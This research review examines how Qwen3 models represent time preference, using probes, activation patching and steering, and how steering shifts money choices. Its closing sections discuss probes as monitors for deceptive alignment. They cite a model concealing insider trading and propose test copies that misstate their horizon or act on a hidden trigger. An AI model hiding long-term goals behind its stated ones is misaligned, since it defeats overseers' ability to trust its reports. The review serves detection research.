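Activation steering adds a chosen vector while the model runs:

h_new = h + α·v

The vector v might point from short-term texts toward long-term ones, and α sets the size and sign of the push. If the push changes the model's choices, the direction can influence them. But a large push can put the network into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce, so successful steering doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction.

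### Where Qwen3-4B processes time

Rios-Sialer and colleagues applied four methods to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and concluded that its temporal preference is located in layers 17 to 35.

| Method | Material | Layers that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Options without time words | Above 95% accuracy from about layer 17, peak at 26 |
| Gradient attribution | Short questions with two options | 21 to 35, with an attention peak at 24 |
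| Gradient attribution | Investment choices, most with deadlines | 17 to 22 for recovery, 26 to 35 for disruption |
| Activation patching | 71 pairs of investment choices | Attention at 21 and 24, MLP at 31 and 35 |

Layers 17 to 35 make up more than half of the network, so agreement on that range is not very informative. The three methods other than probing gave a more specific result, with the attention step in layer 24 ranking near the top in each. In the patching experiment, that step was the only component whose replacement disrupted more than half of the difference between the two answers.

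Layer 24 may still do something more general than weigh time. In a further experiment, the model classified goals, such as cooking a warm dinner for the family or becoming a top chef in the city, as short-term or long-term. The attention step in layer 24 again had the largest effect of any attention step. The researchers leave open whether the two tasks share a representation of time or only a mechanism for choosing between two answers. Patching a choice unrelated to time, such as which of two cities is larger, could show which is the case. The same region also holds other information, since probes in layers 19 to 31 could tell with about 95% accuracy whether a chain of arithmetic contained an earlier error.

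Most of the patching evidence concerns deadlines, which are different from time preference. Both prompts had a deadline in 57 of the 71 pairs, and only ten pairs had no deadline in either prompt. In those ten, the effect of patching was concentrated in attention at layers 21 and 22, and the MLP steps hardly mattered. The sample is small, but it is the closest evidence on where this model's default patience comes from.

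The researchers repeated the patching on nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The attention effect always peaked 60% to 70% of the way through the network. Replacing one attention step restored about 90% of the difference in the smallest models, but at most about 30% in models with 4 billion parameters or more. The figures for the smallest models are less reliable because recovery becomes unstable when a model barely distinguishes the two prompts. If the trend is real, larger models spread this computation over more components, which would make the computation harder to monitor or change in one place.

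### From an ordered scale to a two-way choice

Rios-Sialer and colleagues recorded the model's activations on 4,588 investment prompts to see how it represents deadlines. The deadlines ranged from one second to five centuries, and some prompts had none. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The activations formed clusters ordered by deadline length.

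The direction of this scale varied between words in the prompt. Short deadlines lay at one end of the main axis at some words and at the opposite end at others, so a probe fitted at one word could give reversed readings at another.

The model's activations reorganised over the four tokens that mark the handover from user to assistant in its chat format: a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, and the word "assistant". At the closing marker, the activations still varied smoothly with the deadline, and those for prompts that led to short-term and long-term choices overlapped. By the word "assistant", the two choices formed separate groups, with the deadlines still in order inside each group. The researchers attribute the change to attention because the output of the attention steps reorganised over the same tokens.

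The choice is visible in the activations before the model writes its first word, but it is less clear that the model decides at this point. The prompt allowed only two answers, so the activations eventually had to favour one of them. The two groups were also separated in the earliest layers by the end of the handover. The first layer can use only the individual words of the prompt, so a separation there shows that the wording predicts the choice, not that the model has already weighed the options.

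### A direction that changes the model's answers

The steering vector came from the layer-26 probe. The researchers trained their probes on 300 questions whose options contain no time words, such as a choice between troubleshooting and building an organisation's culture. They gave the model a question followed by one of the two options and read the activation at the option's last token. At layer 26, the probe classified 119 of 120 test texts correctly (99.2%). Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%. The real probe stayed above 95% on a separate set of options with explicit dates and periods.

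This probe identifies the kind of option the model has just read. The researchers supplied that option, so the result doesn't show which kind the model would choose. The probe was about 80% accurate at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, so vocabulary alone accounts for much of its success.

To measure the effect of steering, the researchers calculated the model's average log-probability per token for each option in 20 new questions. The steering score is the long-term option's average minus the short-term option's. It was 0.17 without steering. With α at 20, it rose to about 0.7 when the researchers added the vector at any of layers 19 to 22, but only to 0.40 at layer 26, where the probe worked best. The highest score was 1.39, at layer 22 with α at 50.

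The increase of 1.22 multiplies the odds of the long-term option by about 3.4 per token, since exp(1.22) is about 3.4. If both options were five tokens long, the same increase would multiply the odds of the whole option by about 450. Neither number measures how often the model would pick the long-term option, because the score compares the probabilities of supplied texts and doesn't count choices.

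Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the gap between layers 19 to 22 and layer 26 to the order of the computation. By layer 26, the model has largely settled on its answer, so the information is easy to read but comes too late to change the answer much. This fits the patching results, in which the choice changed between layers 20 and 24.

Steering also changed longer answers. The model answered 13 open questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each answer from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). At layer 19 with α at 50, steering toward the long term raised the average rating by 2.3 points, and steering toward the short term lowered it by 5.7. At layer 26, the changes were +1.0 and −0.1. Asked how a team should handle a major challenge, the model wrote about resilience and shared purpose when steered toward the long term, and about immediate communication and deadlines when steered toward the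 short term. The rater was told to look for time-related words, but a model can use strategic vocabulary without giving later outcomes more weight. At an α of 60 in either direction, the output became incoherent.

### Does the direction carry over to money?

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, ran a harder test of a similar direction on the larger Qwen3-32B, with its written reasoning switched off. They built the direction from 400 questions with a short-term and a long-term answer, such as what a team can deliver in the next 30 days and what position it wants in ten years. The direction is the average activation over the long-term answers minus the average over the short-term ones. They then steered the model while it answered questions about money, which they had not used to build the direction.

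Each question offered a sum now or a sum after a delay of between one hour and ten years, and asked "What should I choose?" The later sum was 1 to 100 times the immediate one. Mráz and Shenk summarise the answers with an indifference multiplier, m\*, the ratio of the later sum to the immediate one at which the model is indifferent. An m\* of 3 for a one-year delay means that 300 dollars in a year is as attractive as 100 dollars now. With the ratios they used, the calculation reduces to:

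m\* = 100^A

A is the share of the range of ratios, on a logarithmic scale, over which the model recommends taking the money now. m\* is 1 if the model always recommends waiting, 10 if it recommends taking the money now over half of the range, and 100, the highest value the test can give, if it never recommends waiting. The table shows the geometric mean over all 12 delays when the researchers steered the model at layer 40 of 64.

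| Steering | Mean indifference multiplier | Answers that recommend waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the short term (α = −128) | 8.34 | 36% |
| None | 2.67 | 55% |
| Toward the long term (α = +128) | 1.12 | 80% |

For comparison, a consistent hyperbolic chooser facing the same offers would have a mean of about 1.7 if its k were 0.0016 per day, the score of the patient models on the Kirby questionnaire, and about 4.2 if its k were 0.013, the human benchmark. The unsteered model falls between the two. Depending on how it was steered, the model became less patient than the human benchmark or more patient than the questionnaire scores.

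The effect was largest at long delays. At ten years, the model steered toward the short term recommended the immediate money in every valid answer, even over a sum 100 times as large. The model steered toward the long term was indifferent when the later sum was just under 1.8 times as large, a return of about 6% a year. These ratios differ by a factor of more than 56, and the gap could be larger because 100 was the highest ratio tested. The median gap across the 12 delays was 4.9-fold.

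A strong push in any direction might change the answers, so Mráz and Shenk also added random vectors of the same length, at right angles to the steering direction. With the steering direction, the multiplier under negative steering was 4.6 to 14.5 times the multiplier under positive steering, depending on the layer. With random vectors, this ratio ranged from 0.39 to 1.69. A ratio of 0.39 is a 2.6-fold change opposite to the expected effect, so a push of this size is disruptive in itself. But only the steering direction changed the multiplier in the expected way at all seven layers.

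In the researchers' earlier test on two-option questions, the added vector at full strength was 36% to 63% as long as the activations it changed. The average length of those activations grew from 202 at layer 24 to 355 at layer 48. If activations also grow across the layers of Qwen3-4B, a vector of fixed length is larger relative to the activations in earlier layers, which could explain part of the advantage of layers 19 to 22 in that model. Scaling the vector to the length of the activations at each layer would remove this difference in relative size.

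The comparison with random vectors rules out general disruption but doesn't show that the direction represents time. Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that their long-term answers tend to be more abstract and preventive, and their short-term ones more urgent and reactive. Used as a probe, the direction was right on 96% of new questions with explicit time words but only 77% of questions without them. Because the effect also transfers to money, time preference is probably part of what the direction changes. A stricter control would use vectors built from urgent and calm answers, or concrete and abstract ones, that cover the same period. If an urgency vector moved the multiplier just as much, it would be misleading to call the original a "patience" vector.

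Mráz and Shenk steered the model on 180 requests from TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model plans transport, accommodation, meals and sights for each day of a trip. Moderate steering toward the long term raised the share of common-sense checks that the plans passed. Steering toward the short term and the strongest steering toward the long term both lowered it. Planning a trip involves no choice between an earlier and a later reward, so greater patience doesn't obviously explain the improvement. The steering direction may also affect how thorough or systematic the model is, but the researchers don't know which checks changed.

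Two other points limit what the money result shows about the model's own preference. The question asks for advice, so steering may have changed what the model assumes about the user. Mráz and Shenk also did not compare steering with a plain instruction to think long-term. Such an instruction moved two of the models that Mazyaki and colleagues tested across nearly the whole price list, so steering may have no more effect than a sentence in the prompt.

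### Risk, patience and the job search

Steering a model's risk preference can also change its time preference. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen (2025) trained a probe on prompts that drew out cautious or risk-seeking answers and found a single axis that ordered the models' lottery choices. Steering a model toward risk-seeking along this axis lowered its discount rate, and steering it toward caution raised the rate.

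In people, risk aversion tends to go with patience. The link runs the other way in the models, although the paper's full title refers to mirroring human biases. A simple explanation is that the models treat later payments as less certain. A less risk-averse model would then be more willing to wait, even if its time preference had not changed. GPT-4's explanations to Goli and Singh are consistent with this, since they discussed risk more as the delay grew. Changing the risk axis had only a weak effect on how much the models kept when dividing money with someone else, so it did not affect all economic choices alike.

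Researchers could check this explanation by repeating the steering with payments the prompt describes as guaranteed, and with riskless choices where both payments arrive on the same day. If the effect on patience disappeared once payment was certain, the axis would be changing beliefs about risk.

Cook and colleagues ran into the same ambiguity in their job-search task, where any round might be the last, so waiting for a better offer is risky. They built one vector for patience and another for risk tolerance, each from pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words. Each vector worked in some cases but not others, and neither was clearly better. In the example they plot, steering with the risk vector moved Phi 4's estimated β over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but left Gemma 3's unchanged at every strength.

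Steering did work on Gemma 3 in a simpler task, where the model split a sum of money with another player. A strong enough fairness vector moved it from keeping everything toward equal shares. Cook and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the job search makes good vectors hard to find, or that some preferences are spread thinly through the network. Alternatively, Gemma's β may come from a rule of thumb about wages, in which case there might be no patience setting for any vector to change.

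The change in Phi 4's β may also overstate the change in its behaviour. β is very sensitive to the lowest wage the model will accept, so a vector that made the model only slightly choosier about offers would make it look much more patient.

### Comparing an internal horizon with a stated one

Some researchers hope to use these methods to check what a model reports about itself. *What is temporal awareness?*, the introduction to an open research project, distinguishes the horizon a model states from the internal horizon its activations imply. It describes the internal horizon as the point at which the model stops caring about the future. A model might recommend something harmless and short-term while its activations are oriented toward a long plan, and the project proposes treating this mismatch as a warning sign. Mráz and Shenk also note that such a model would be hard to evaluate from its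 outputs alone.

The proposal has a precedent. The project cites linear probes that detected strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model almost perfectly, for instance when it concealed insider trading. In those cases, the researchers knew when the model was deceiving, so they could check the probe. Nobody knows a language model's true time horizon, and existing probes have learned from other labels:

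- whether a text describes a short-term or long-term option
- which deadline the prompt contains
- which of two options the model is about to choose.

None of these is the weight the model gives to later outcomes. A model that summarises a 50-year climate plan should have long-term activations even if it has no long-term goals. Comparing a probe's reading with a stated horizon would then produce false alarms whenever the conversation was about something distant in time. The comparison would also need a scale in days or years, and the reversals that Rios-Sialer and colleagues found within a single prompt show that such a scale may not hold from one word to the next.

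Information can also be readable from a model's activations without affecting its choice. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 represented the deadlines in order internally, but with deadlines of one to five years it usually chose whichever payment was listed first in the prompt. Likewise, errors in chains of arithmetic were easy to read from the activations but barely affected the model's confidence in its output. An internal horizon that has no effect on behaviour would be a poor basis for a warning.

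In one of the project's own tests, of whether a model plans ahead when writing code, a probe seemed to reveal more than it did. The function's name and inputs predicted the result as well as the model's activations did. The project therefore now compares every probe with a series of simpler predictors. For time horizons, the simplest would be a classifier that uses only the words of the conversation, since a probe that can't outperform it provides no information beyond what can be learned from the text.

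### What would count as a real mismatch

Researchers could train copies of a model to have known time horizons, for example by rewarding one for each round separately and another for its total over ten rounds. Before using a probe on other models, they would check that it distinguishes the copies on new tasks, including tasks that separate time horizon from urgency and abstraction. For example, starting to save today for a pension in 40 years is urgent but long-term, while choosing the principle that should decide tonight's vote is abstract but short-term.

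The researchers would then train another copy to act on the ten-round total while stating that only the current round matters. A useful probe should still detect the long horizon in this copy, even if it was trained only on copies that describe themselves correctly. Some training might fail to produce the intended horizon, so the researchers would also need to test the copies on choices with consequences, such as those in the prisoner's dilemma against a later self.

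| Stated horizon | Probe reading | Choices with consequences | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Long | Long | A real mismatch, if changing the activations also changes the choices |
| Short | Long | Short | The model represents the long term without acting on it, or is not acting on it yet |
| Short | Short | Long | The statement is wrong and the probe missed it |

Researchers could test the first case by removing the long-term direction from the activations. The copy should then stop giving up points for later rounds but still choose the larger of two immediate rewards. Removing an urgency direction should not have the same effect.

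The second case matters most for deceptive alignment, because behaviour during a test can't distinguish a model that hides a long-term goal from a harmless one that only represents the long term. Researchers could train copies that act on a long horizon only after a trigger appears, and compare them with copies that read and write about the distant future but never act on it. If a probe could tell the two groups apart before the trigger appeared, even for triggers it had not been trained on, it would provide a warning that the model's statements and choices could not.
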